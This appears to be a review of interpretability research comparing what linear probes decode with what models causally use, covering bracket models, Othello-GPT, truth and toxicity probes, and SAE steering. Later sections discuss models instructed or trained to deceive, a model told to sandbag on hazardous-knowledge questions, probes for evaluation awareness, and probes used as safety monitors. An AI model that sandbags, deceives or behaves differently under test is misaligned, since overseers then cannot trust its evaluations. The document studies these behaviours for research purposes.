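Activation patching showed where the model retrieves the bracket type. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, kept the cases in which the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket, and restored activations from the original run one at a time. Restoring the activation at the closing position recovered none of the original prediction before the second layer's attention and all of it afterwards. They point out that the full recovery was inevitable, because no later step brings in information from other positions. The lack of recovery before that attention step is more informative, because it means the closing position did not yet hold the bracket type.

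Sharma and colleagues then trained the same architecture on template sentences in which a final verb had to agree with the subject, with up to three prepositional phrases in between. The models were right more than 99% of the time. Masking the edge from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they masked both edges. A probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural with at least 99% accuracy, and a probe for the count of intervening nouns worked on familiar sentences but failed on unfamiliar ones. They describe this as the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, but they report no ablation of the noun count, so the evidence that the models don't use it is thin.

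### What the bracket ablation could not detect

The null result for depth depends on the choice of metric. After `([`, the next closing bracket must be `]`, even if six more brackets were open before it. In the training strings, depth affects the next symbol only when no bracket is open, so the string may end, or when the maximum depth is reached, so a bracket must close. The accuracy score covers neither case. To test more directly whether the model uses depth, one could ablate depth and measure how much probability the model gives to opening another bracket at the maximum.

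The result of the ablation also depends on where it was done. The probes read the final residual stream, and the description of the ablation suggests that it took place there too, after the attention step that fetches the bracket type. Suppose a program uses an index $i$ to look up a value $v_i$ and then returns the value. Deleting $i$ makes the program fail only if it is deleted before the lookup.

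Sharma and colleagues also tested the earlier step. An attention head multiplies the activation by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key, and the dot product of a query and a key gives the attention score between their positions. The researchers mapped the probe's directions into query and key space, removed them there and recomputed the attention. The weight on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 when the subspace had 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when it had 32. So the decoded directions appear to help determine where the head attends. Removing them from the residual stream had little effect, which suggests they were not needed there but does not show that they are unused.

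This evidence has gaps too. The subspaces presumably come from the distance probe, since a regression for depth supplies only one direction, so the test provides little evidence about depth. The paper also reports no comparison with random subspaces in the query and key spaces, even though removing a random two-dimensional subspace from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 20 points, and removing a random eight-dimensional one lowered it by 49. Random removal, the control from amnesic probing, shows that the residual stream was sensitive to this kind of edit, so the null result for distance was not simply due to a weak intervention. The null result is limited, however, because removing 16 distance-probe dimensions lowered accuracy by 32 points on average, with a standard deviation of 45.

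A linear probe could read the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction did far less damage than masking the attention edge. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the bracket type must pass through it. The ablation probably left much of the type information in place along other directions. If the ablation could miss a variable that the model needs for every scored prediction, a null result for depth is weaker evidence than it appears.

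Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, got the opposite result on a related task. The strings interleave several independent bracket sequences, each with its own depth, and the model must list every symbol that could come next. A closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so the correct answer depends on depth throughout the string. Singh trained a linear probe for each depth, took the main direction from its weights and removed it from the final activations. The share of strings with every position correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

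That score exaggerates small errors. If a model gets 90% of positions right and its errors are independent, it gets only about 7% of 25-symbol strings entirely right. Singh also passed the edited activations straight to the output layer without rerunning the transformer, so the experiment shows that the output layer reads the depth direction but doesn't show how the model computes depth. The result still contrasts usefully with the other bracket models, because ablation at the very end had a large effect when the output itself depended on depth.

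All of these bracket models have one or two layers. Sharma and colleagues also chose tasks that a model can solve by retrieving one token, which may favour a single attention edge over computation spread across many directions. Even among their bracket models, one training run produced a model that retrieves the token in the first layer instead of the second. They expect that the gap between what can be decoded and what is necessary could be smaller on tasks that require a model to combine several variables.

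### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the same colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. To find the legal moves, a player needs to know the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times during the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the previous moves, such as "E3", and was never given the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without the games that began with it. The illegal-move rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had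 not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network but more than 25% wrong on a random one, so they were not computing the board by themselves.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and used gradient descent to adjust the activation until the probe's output switched to the opposite colour. They then compared the model's $N$ most probable moves with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence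 that the activations found by the probe affect the model's predictions. Li and colleagues also concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly, but this result depended on their choice of labels.

### How the wrong label hid a linear feature

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found the better label by looking at individual neurons. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes neurons that fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another during odd moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped during even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, so the natural distinction is between the discs of the player about to move and the opponent's.

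Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on these labels and repeated the editing experiment. To flip a disc, they added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer. They also tested erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty". The errors in the table are averages per case.

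| Probe or edit | Best probe accuracy (%) | Errors after flipping a disc | Errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0 | – | – |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A small calculation shows how a label can hide a feature. For an occupied square, let $c$ be $+1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white, and let $s$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Then $r = sc$ is $+1$ when the disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose the activation contains $r$ and $s$, that the two are independent, and that each is equally often positive and negative. The colour is $c = sr$, which has zero correlation with both $r$ and $s$:

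$$\mathbb{E}[cr] = \mathbb{E}[s r^2] = \mathbb{E}[s] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[cs] = \mathbb{E}[r s^2] = \mathbb{E}[r] = 0.$$

A least-squares linear probe for black against white therefore gives both entries, $s$ and $r$, zero weight, even though together they determine the colour exactly. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate $c = |s + r| - 1$, which is correct in all four cases and needs only two ReLU units, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this. His own linear probes became nearly perfect when he trained them on only the odd or only the even moves, and they worked reasonably well on the other moves when he reversed their output.

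The real black/white probe did better than this calculation suggests because it could recognise empty squares and use other clues. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a baseline that used which player had placed each disc but ignored all flips. It was right about 80% of squares, compared with 74% for the linear black/white probe. On the mine/yours version of the task, a similar baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. The mine/yours probe was therefore reading the results of flips, whereas the black/white probe could have reached its score without them.

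A researcher using the wrong label could also misread an intervention. Adding the "mine" direction makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns. Its effect on the colour would average to zero over all turns, so the researcher might conclude that the direction had nothing to do with colour. Li and colleagues avoided this because their edits followed the gradient of a nonlinear probe. The slope of $c = sr$ with respect to $r$ is $s$, so the gradient can push in opposite directions on the two players' turns.

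Their edits worked almost as well as the later linear ones, so no one could tell from the edits alone that the feature had a simpler description. The clue came from reading what individual neurons responded to. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem the obvious categories to a person watching the game.

### Where to edit, and how much a successful edit proves

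The Othello results also depend on where the experimenters intervened. Li and colleagues got the best results by editing the last position from the fourth layer onward. In one example, they edited a square after the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back, probably because that layer could still use unedited information from earlier moves. Repeating the edit at later layers made it last. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but too few layers remained for the model to compute the new legal moves. An experimenter who tried only a late edit could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the board.

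Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers undo the edit. The number needed varies, however. In individual cases, Nanda had already changed the predictions by reversing one direction after the fourth layer, although this took some tuning.

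Extra linear copies of the board within one layer do not seem to be the explanation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports removing the two directions that separate a square's three states at the fifth layer, then training a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three states. This tested only what a probe could decode at one layer, so the information may still survive at other layers or in a nonlinear form.

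A successful edit also does not identify the exact direction the model uses. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of models that learn several versions of the rules, used probes trained on one version to edit boards from another. The edits worked nearly as well as those made with probes trained on the correct version, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. This is possible because a vector at an acute angle to the right direction still has a component along it. If the cosine between them is 0.5, doubling the strength of the edit gives the same change along the right direction, and the edit will work as long as the rest of the vector does little harm.

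A list of directions can also leave out structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced the 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares, with a probe that combines a vector for the square and a vector for the state. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe reached 99% accuracy using fewer parameters than the linear probes. They could also derive the linear directions from its weights. Edits based on either kind of probe brought the errors close to zero, even when the edits changed several squares at once. However, they searched over edit strengths separately for each test case, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength.

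The model may not always need its internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This remained true when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the model may be able to use a simpler rule. But editing the internal board in the second half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the predictions still depended on the board, even if the model had another way to make them.

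## Truth and toxicity probes in Gemma: features the probe reads and features the model uses

In Othello, researchers could calculate the correct board and check that an edit produced the right legal moves, but they can't do this for truth or toxicity in ordinary text. A probe for either may have learned something that only correlates with it in the training data. Even if the probe has learned the right property, the features it reads may not be the ones that affect the output. Two 2026 studies used dictionaries to separate these two groups in Google's Gemma 2 models.

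### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

Both studies draw on earlier work with the LLaMA-2 models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first used activation patching to find where the models might store the truth of a statement. One prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the Chicago run one at a time. Three groups of activations made "TRUE" more likely relative to "FALSE": those at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The first group probably encodes the city and the last the answer, so they looked for truth in the middle group.

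A probe trained there could still learn something other than truth. LLaMA-2-70B gives true statements about cities a higher probability than false ones (the correlation is 0.85), so a probe might learn to recognise likely text. For negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the correlation is −0.63, so the true ones tend to be less probable. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both forms separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on statements together with their negations, so that a close association between a city and a country no longer predicted the label.

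Intervening along the directions that the probes found made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Several kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but the direction from the mean activation of false statements to the mean activation of true ones affected the output more than the other probes' directions did.

The best direction for reading truth from activations is not always the best one for changing it, even when truth has a single direction of its own. Suppose truth $t = \pm 1$ adds $t\,(1,0)$ to the activation, and an unrelated property $f = \pm 2$ adds $f\,(1,1)$. True statements then have activations $(3,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, and false ones have $(1,2)$ and $(-3,-2)$. A maximum-margin probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives exactly $t$. But adding the probe's direction, $(1,-1)$, to an activation raises $t$ by 2 and also lowers $f$ by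 1. Adding the difference between the class means, $(2,0)$, changes only truth, but a classifier that uses this direction with a threshold of zero gets half of the cases wrong.

### Ranking latents by alignment and by sensitivity

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues decomposed a truth probe into SAE latents in *Decodability is Not Causality* (preprint, September 2026). They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They used an existing probe, TTPD, which estimates a direction for truth separately from the effect of negation. At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is completely reversed.

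They used an SAE with 16,384 latents for the same layer and ranked the latents in two ways. The first ranking measures how well a latent's decoder direction $d_j$ lines up with the probe's weights $w$. The second measures how sensitive the answer is to the latent's activation $z_j$:

$$\text{alignment}_j = \lvert w\cdot d_j\rvert, \qquad \text{sensitivity}_j = \mathbb{E}\left\lvert\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\right\rvert .$$

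Here $m$ is the model's score (logit) for "True" minus its score for "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. The rank correlation across the dictionary was 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then formed three groups of equal size. The shared group contained the latents near the top of both rankings. The probe-only group contained the latents most aligned with the probe, except those that also ranked high for sensitivity. The third group contained random latents. The researchers ablated each group and counted how often the answer flipped. Ablating 16 shared latents flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only latents flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%.

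The 27% comes from a favourable group size. With 96 shared latents the rate rose to 31%, but with all 126 it fell to 10%, because the lower-ranked latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Over five resamples of the data with 23 latents per group, the rates were 10.5% for shared, 5.9% for probe-only and 1.0% for random latents.

They also compared removing several other sets of 16 latents with removing the whole probe direction. The readout shift in the table is the relative change in the probe's own score.

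| What they removed | Answers flipped (%) | Readout shift |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 | – |
| Latents chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared latents | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Latents with highest alignment | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Latents with highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.8 | 0.00 |

### What the coherence check can detect

An ablation that breaks the model would also change its answers, so Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flip only if the model still gave valid answers. They measured coherence as the share of outputs that were either "True" or "False", which stayed at 100% for every group. The whole next-token distribution also shifted only slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats for the shared latents.

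These checks make it unlikely that the ablation wrecked the output, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also score 100% for coherence, so the direction of the flips matters. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Most flips were bound to go towards "False" because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. But 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with only 4% of the "False" ones.

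The flips lowered the model's accuracy under the deceptive instruction from 40.3% to 33.0%. Given the number of flips, this drop implies that about 74 correct answers became wrong and 16 wrong ones became correct. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared latents carry the evidence for "True" that the probe reads, so removing them pushes the answer towards "False" whether or not the statement is true. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must have been on true statements, where "False" is the answer required by the deceptive instruction, so the ablation mostly made the model follow that instruction more often. A researcher who saw only the flip rate might have called these latents "deception features" and expected their removal to restore honesty.

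The effect also varied by subject. In a balanced sample of 12 categories, ablation flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations and none about classes of animals. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model was more confident in some categories, so that a small change in $m$ wasn't enough to reverse its sign.

### How much of the difference the selection built in

Part of this result follows from how the groups were formed. A flip is a change in the sign of $m$, and every shared latent had to rank high for its influence on $m$. The probe-only group excluded those latents. It consisted of the highest-aligned latents that remained, whereas the shared latents could come from further down the alignment ranking, so the probe-only group was likely to move the probe's readout more.

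The selection does not explain everything, because ablating the latents with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4% of answers. This is probably because neither ranking accounts for how active a latent is. Ablating a latent that is already at zero changes nothing, however sensitive the answer is to it. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared group works better because its latents are both active and aligned, but this would need a separate test that measures activity.

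Removing 16 random latents flipped few answers, but this is a weak control because most latents in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given input, and removing the random ones barely changed the output distribution. The most aligned latents are a more useful comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared latents, but flipped half as many answers, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why removing the shared latents flipped more.

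Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only latents and 1.0% for random ones. The order is the same as in the headline figures, so it is not just a result of fitting the rankings to particular statements, but the gap between shared and probe-only latents is much smaller. Testing on held-out statements also can't remove the bias from selecting latents by their influence on the same output measure.

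The most informative comparison is with the set chosen by alignment and activation. Tiwari and colleagues trained a weight for each latent so that a small number of latents reproduced the probe's score, without using the model's answers. This set shared only 3 of its 16 latents with the most aligned ones, yet removing it flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction. Removing it also changed the probe's readout the most. So the latents that contributed most to the probe's score were also the ones whose removal changed the most answers. This is good evidence against judging a latent by its alignment with a probe's weights. It does not show that this probe reads something the model does not use, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction has a causal effect.

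The list of latents that a probe reads can be unstable. A logistic regression on the same data was at least 98% accurate on its training data at every regularisation strength, but its 30 most important latents changed almost completely between no regularisation and the strongest setting. Tiwari and colleagues therefore used TTPD, which has no such setting. Another probe, trained on Qwen3-8B, detects code that cheats its tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of this probe's score, so most of what the probe read was missing from the dictionary. Ablating latents changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the real activations.

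### Tracing a probe score back through the model

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores through many layers. They replaced the model's MLPs (the parts of each layer that process every token position separately) with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose latents rebuild the outputs of MLPs in their own and later layers. Attribution through this replacement gives a graph whose nodes are latents at particular layers and positions, and whose edges are estimates of how much one latent contributes to another. Researchers usually trace such graphs back from the next-token logit. In Concept-Targeted Attribution, Palit and colleagues trace them back from a linear probe's score instead.

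In one example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the next word is "removed". A graph for that word explains the harmless continuation, but not how the model came to represent the quotation's toxicity. A graph for the toxicity probe can address that.

For each prompt, they built both graphs and sorted the nodes into three groups, which were nodes only in the probe graph, nodes only in the logit graph, and nodes in both. They ablated each group, then measured the probe score and how often the most likely next token changed. The results for Gemma-2-2B are below. Node counts are approximate averages.

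| Nodes removed | Toxicity: nodes | Probe score | Tokens changed (%) | Truth: nodes | Probe score | Tokens changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 102.5 | 0 | – | 41.9 | 0 |
| Probe graph only | 190 | 41.3 | 0 | 168 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Logit graph only | 347 | 101.8 | 100 | 297 | 41.8 | 100 |
| Both graphs | 166 | 36.5 | 38 | 190 | 2.9 | 67 |

In the toxicity results, removing one group of nodes lowered the probe score without changing the next token, and removing another group changed the token without affecting the score. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. Sentiment and a probe for multi-step reasoning showed the same pattern, except that the logit-only effect for multi-step reasoning was 92% instead of 100%.

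Truthfulness was an exception. Removing its probe-only nodes changed 25% of the next tokens and lowered the score by less than a third. Palit and colleagues say they used 50 prompts per concept, but 25% of 50 is not a whole number, so the percentages must come from a different number of prompts. They suggest that the model needs some of the same machinery to assess a fact and to produce the next word. Llama-3.2-1B also showed the dissociation for toxicity, but its truth probe was right only 55% of the time, which is too inaccurate to settle the question about truth.

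The selection affects this design even more than the SAE design. To keep a graph readable, Palit and colleagues pruned it to the nodes that account for 80% of the estimated effect on its target. A node that appears only in the probe graph therefore already had a low estimated effect on the next token. When removing it leaves the token unchanged, that confirms the attribution was accurate but doesn't establish that the model has separate machinery for recognising toxicity and for writing. The reported ablations also include no random groups of nodes for comparison, and any change of token counts, even to a synonym or nonsense. Removing some 350 nodes chosen for their effect on the top token should change that token.

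The row for nodes in both graphs, which the selection does not bias either way, suggests considerable overlap. Removing these 166 nodes lowered the toxicity score by 66, more than removing the 190 probe-only nodes did, and changed 38% of tokens. For truth, the shared nodes accounted for nearly the whole score. In both cases the nodes with the most effect on the probe also affected the output, although Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separable circuits.

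Palit and colleagues also read the texts that activated individual latents. Two latents in the first layer predicted much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. The second also appeared for 87 of 100 film reviews and was about equally active on positive and negative ones. They describe it there as a sign of the style of film reviews. One latent in the truth graphs, which they call a falsehood detector, responds to the names of cities and countries. Responding to place names isn't enough to identify "The capital of France is Berlin" as false, so the latent's connection with falsehood may come from the kinds of statements in the dataset. The ablations couldn't have revealed this because they removed more than a hundred nodes at a time.

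### Two labels that agree on every training example

A truth probe can also fail to isolate truth, whatever features the model uses. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Let $t = \pm 1$ be the bit, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an ally and $-1$ for a rival. The prescribed answer is $a = st$. The algebra is the same as for the colours in Othello, but here the problem comes from the training examples. If they all involve allies, $s$ is always $+1$ and $a$ equals $t$, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

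With rivals, the prescribed answer $a$ is always the opposite of the truth $t$, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals every time, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or erased what it knew.

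The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probe might also have read a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that required the model to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model following an instruction to deceive, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which makes simple copying unlikely in that case.

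Validation on familiar data would not have revealed the problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu trained one probe on a reference prompt and another on a variant of it. Both probes scored perfectly on new ally trials that used the variant. On a shared set of rival trials, their AUROCs were 0.986 and 0.080.

Jayabahu then steered with both kinds of direction. In the instructed Gemma model, when the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 37% to 52% under steering at layer 32 along the mixed probe's direction. It ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-only probe's direction, even though the mixed probe was better at reading the truth. These results don't establish that the model uses either direction to carry the truth to its answer, because steering the same way on every trial could simply favour one answer, as the ablation in Gemma favoured "False".

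### Evaluation awareness

Some safety tests depend on the model behaving as it would with real users. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but they used one with 0.816 in later experiments because it worked better across datasets. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special characters scored below 0.6.

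They then told the model to do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. If steering raises accuracy to $A$ (in percent), the share recovered is

$$R = \frac{A - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}.$$

When Nguyen and colleagues steered the model with probe directions, it recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points, at every strength they tried. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. They suggest that when the model sandbags, it doesn't use the representation that the probes read.

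That may be right, but the experiment gave the model little reason to use it. The prompt already instructed the model to underperform, so the model didn't need to work out whether it was being tested. We can therefore learn little from this result about a model that decides for itself to sandbag when it recognises a test.

A steering experiment can also fail for technical reasons. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports strong probes for the same distinction in other models, including Gemma-2-9B, where steering at a single layer had almost no effect. Its main causal tests therefore steer at several layers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, includes a check, set in advance, that steering at the position of the answer changes the answer. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so the study treats its other steering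 results as uninterpretable instead of as evidence that the model ignores the probed information. For evaluation awareness, one such check would be whether steering changes the model's reply when it is asked directly whether it is being tested.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered with SAE latents, which recovered up to 25% of the lost accuracy. The questions have four options, so a model that stopped sandbagging and guessed at random would get 25% right, and $R$ would be 22%. A latent labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the latents changed what the model believed or only added noise. Noise is a serious possibility, because random guessing would recover about as much accuracy as the latents did.

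### Detection without causation

Someone who uses a probe only as a detector can reply that causal effects don't matter, because a feature can predict the label without affecting the output. In the first example worked by hand, the entry that had no effect on the output was the perfect predictor. For some purposes, a lack of effect is even an advantage. For example, a monitor for toxic content should respond to the message quoted in the harassment report even though the model's next word is harmless.

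Google DeepMind uses probes in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The model already computes the activations when it reads a prompt, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. The best probes did about as well as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the requests. Combining the two, with only the uncertain 8% of cases passed to Flash, gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. These results informed the probes that the company put into its products. A probe can flag these requests whether or not its direction influences Gemini's answer.

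The reply holds only if activations and label are related in the same way on the inputs the detector will meet. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. One reason is that a probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is −0.99, and the probe misses the request. A probe that takes the highest score returns 5 both times, but each extra harmless token is another chance for a false alarm, so Kramár and colleagues tested on long harmless prompts as well as long attacks. Probes that used maxima handled length better, but good results across other kinds of input also required varied training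 data.

Other results on changed inputs are mixed. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, with the same model. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe that detects when a model has mixed up items in its prompt continued to outperform the model's own confidence in all six models tested, under new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interference. A user can't tell from a high score on familiar data whether a probe will still work on changed inputs. Even if the AUROC stays high, a threshold can fail, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and wouldn't change if every score rose by the same amount.

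A detector needs testing even when there is evidence that the model uses the feature it reads. Such evidence might give some reason to expect the detector to keep working, because a feature that a behaviour depends on can't disappear while the behaviour continues, unless the model has another route to it, whereas a by-product can. But in Jayabahu's probes, the ally-only direction influenced the answer more than the mixed one did, and still failed to detect the truth on rivals. Changing the task could also make the mixed probe fail. When mixed directions from the reward-trained Gemma were frozen and applied to prompts in which the model had to infer the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.28, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

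Whether the reply succeeds also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. People can label a request as harmful or a quotation as toxic by reading it, so they can check a detector against new examples. They have no comparable label for whether a model believes it is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues labelled prompts by where they came from, and on reading the errors they found that the probe often classified mathematics questions from real users as tests. The probe may work well as a detector of prompts that resemble benchmarks, but AUROC on labelled prompts can't establish that its score measures the model's awareness, which is an internal state.

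## What activates a dictionary latent and what the latent does to the output

A dictionary latent's label usually describes what activates the latent, which may not match what the latent does to the output. Researchers have compared the two by steering and ablating individual latents, and the results vary by latent, layer and dictionary.

### Activating examples and the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers label a latent by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a person or a language model what those passages have in common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, as one of the papers that established this practice. Templeton and colleagues (2024), who trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, also used attribution and ablation to study latents on particular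 inputs, and steered the model to see whether its output changed as the labels suggested.

The best-known example is a latent that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its activation, the model talked about the bridge. Anthropic briefly put a steered version online in May 2024, and it sometimes answered as if it were the bridge.

This is better evidence than the activating passages alone, because a label based on the latent's inputs predicted a change in the output, and the prediction could have failed. But the researchers judged success by reading a few outputs, and the bridge is an easy case because the same words show that a text is about the bridge and that the model is writing about it. For a latent labelled "gender bias", it is much less obvious what turning it up should do.

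### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet on bias and politics

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tested 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added each latent's direction to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the steered model multiple-choice tests. The tests covered general knowledge, medical question answering, social stereotypes (the BBQ question set), abortion and immigration.

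For all 29 latents, steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside this range. A change in the bias score there might only mean that the model had stopped working properly, so the researchers looked for effects on bias and politics within the range. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a concurrent study, describes similar trade-offs between changing a behaviour and preserving performance.

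Some effects matched the labels. Changing a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the same change to a latent for left-wing ideologies reduced those answers by 47%. Others did not. A latent active on discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although it is not necessarily active in contexts that involve age bias. The anti-abortion latent also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent specifically about immigration raised them by 3.9%.

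Anthropic points out that an automatic label gives the topic of the passages that activate a latent, not the direction of the latent's effect on the output. Discussions of gender bias include both stereotypes and criticism of them, so the label "gender bias" doesn't show whether turning up the latent will make the model's answers more or less biased.

It is unclear whether the unexpected effects come from a flaw in the latents. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in training text, so changing a model's opinion on one may affect its opinion on the other, whatever the method. In preliminary tests on these two topics, changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering. The study also steered the model while it read the question, which could have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered. All 29 latents related to bias or politics,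 and the published results don't compare them with unrelated directions of the same size. The results still show that activating examples were an unreliable guide to the side effects.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent one score for how well its direction matches the tokens that activate it and another for how well its direction matches the tokens it promotes. Both scores start from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to a vector inside the model. Applying it to a latent's decoder direction $d_j$ gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, and the 20 tokens with the highest logits form a list $\ell$.

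To compute the input score, they took up to 100 sentences on which the latent was strongly active and found the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of $T$ that is also in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|} .$$

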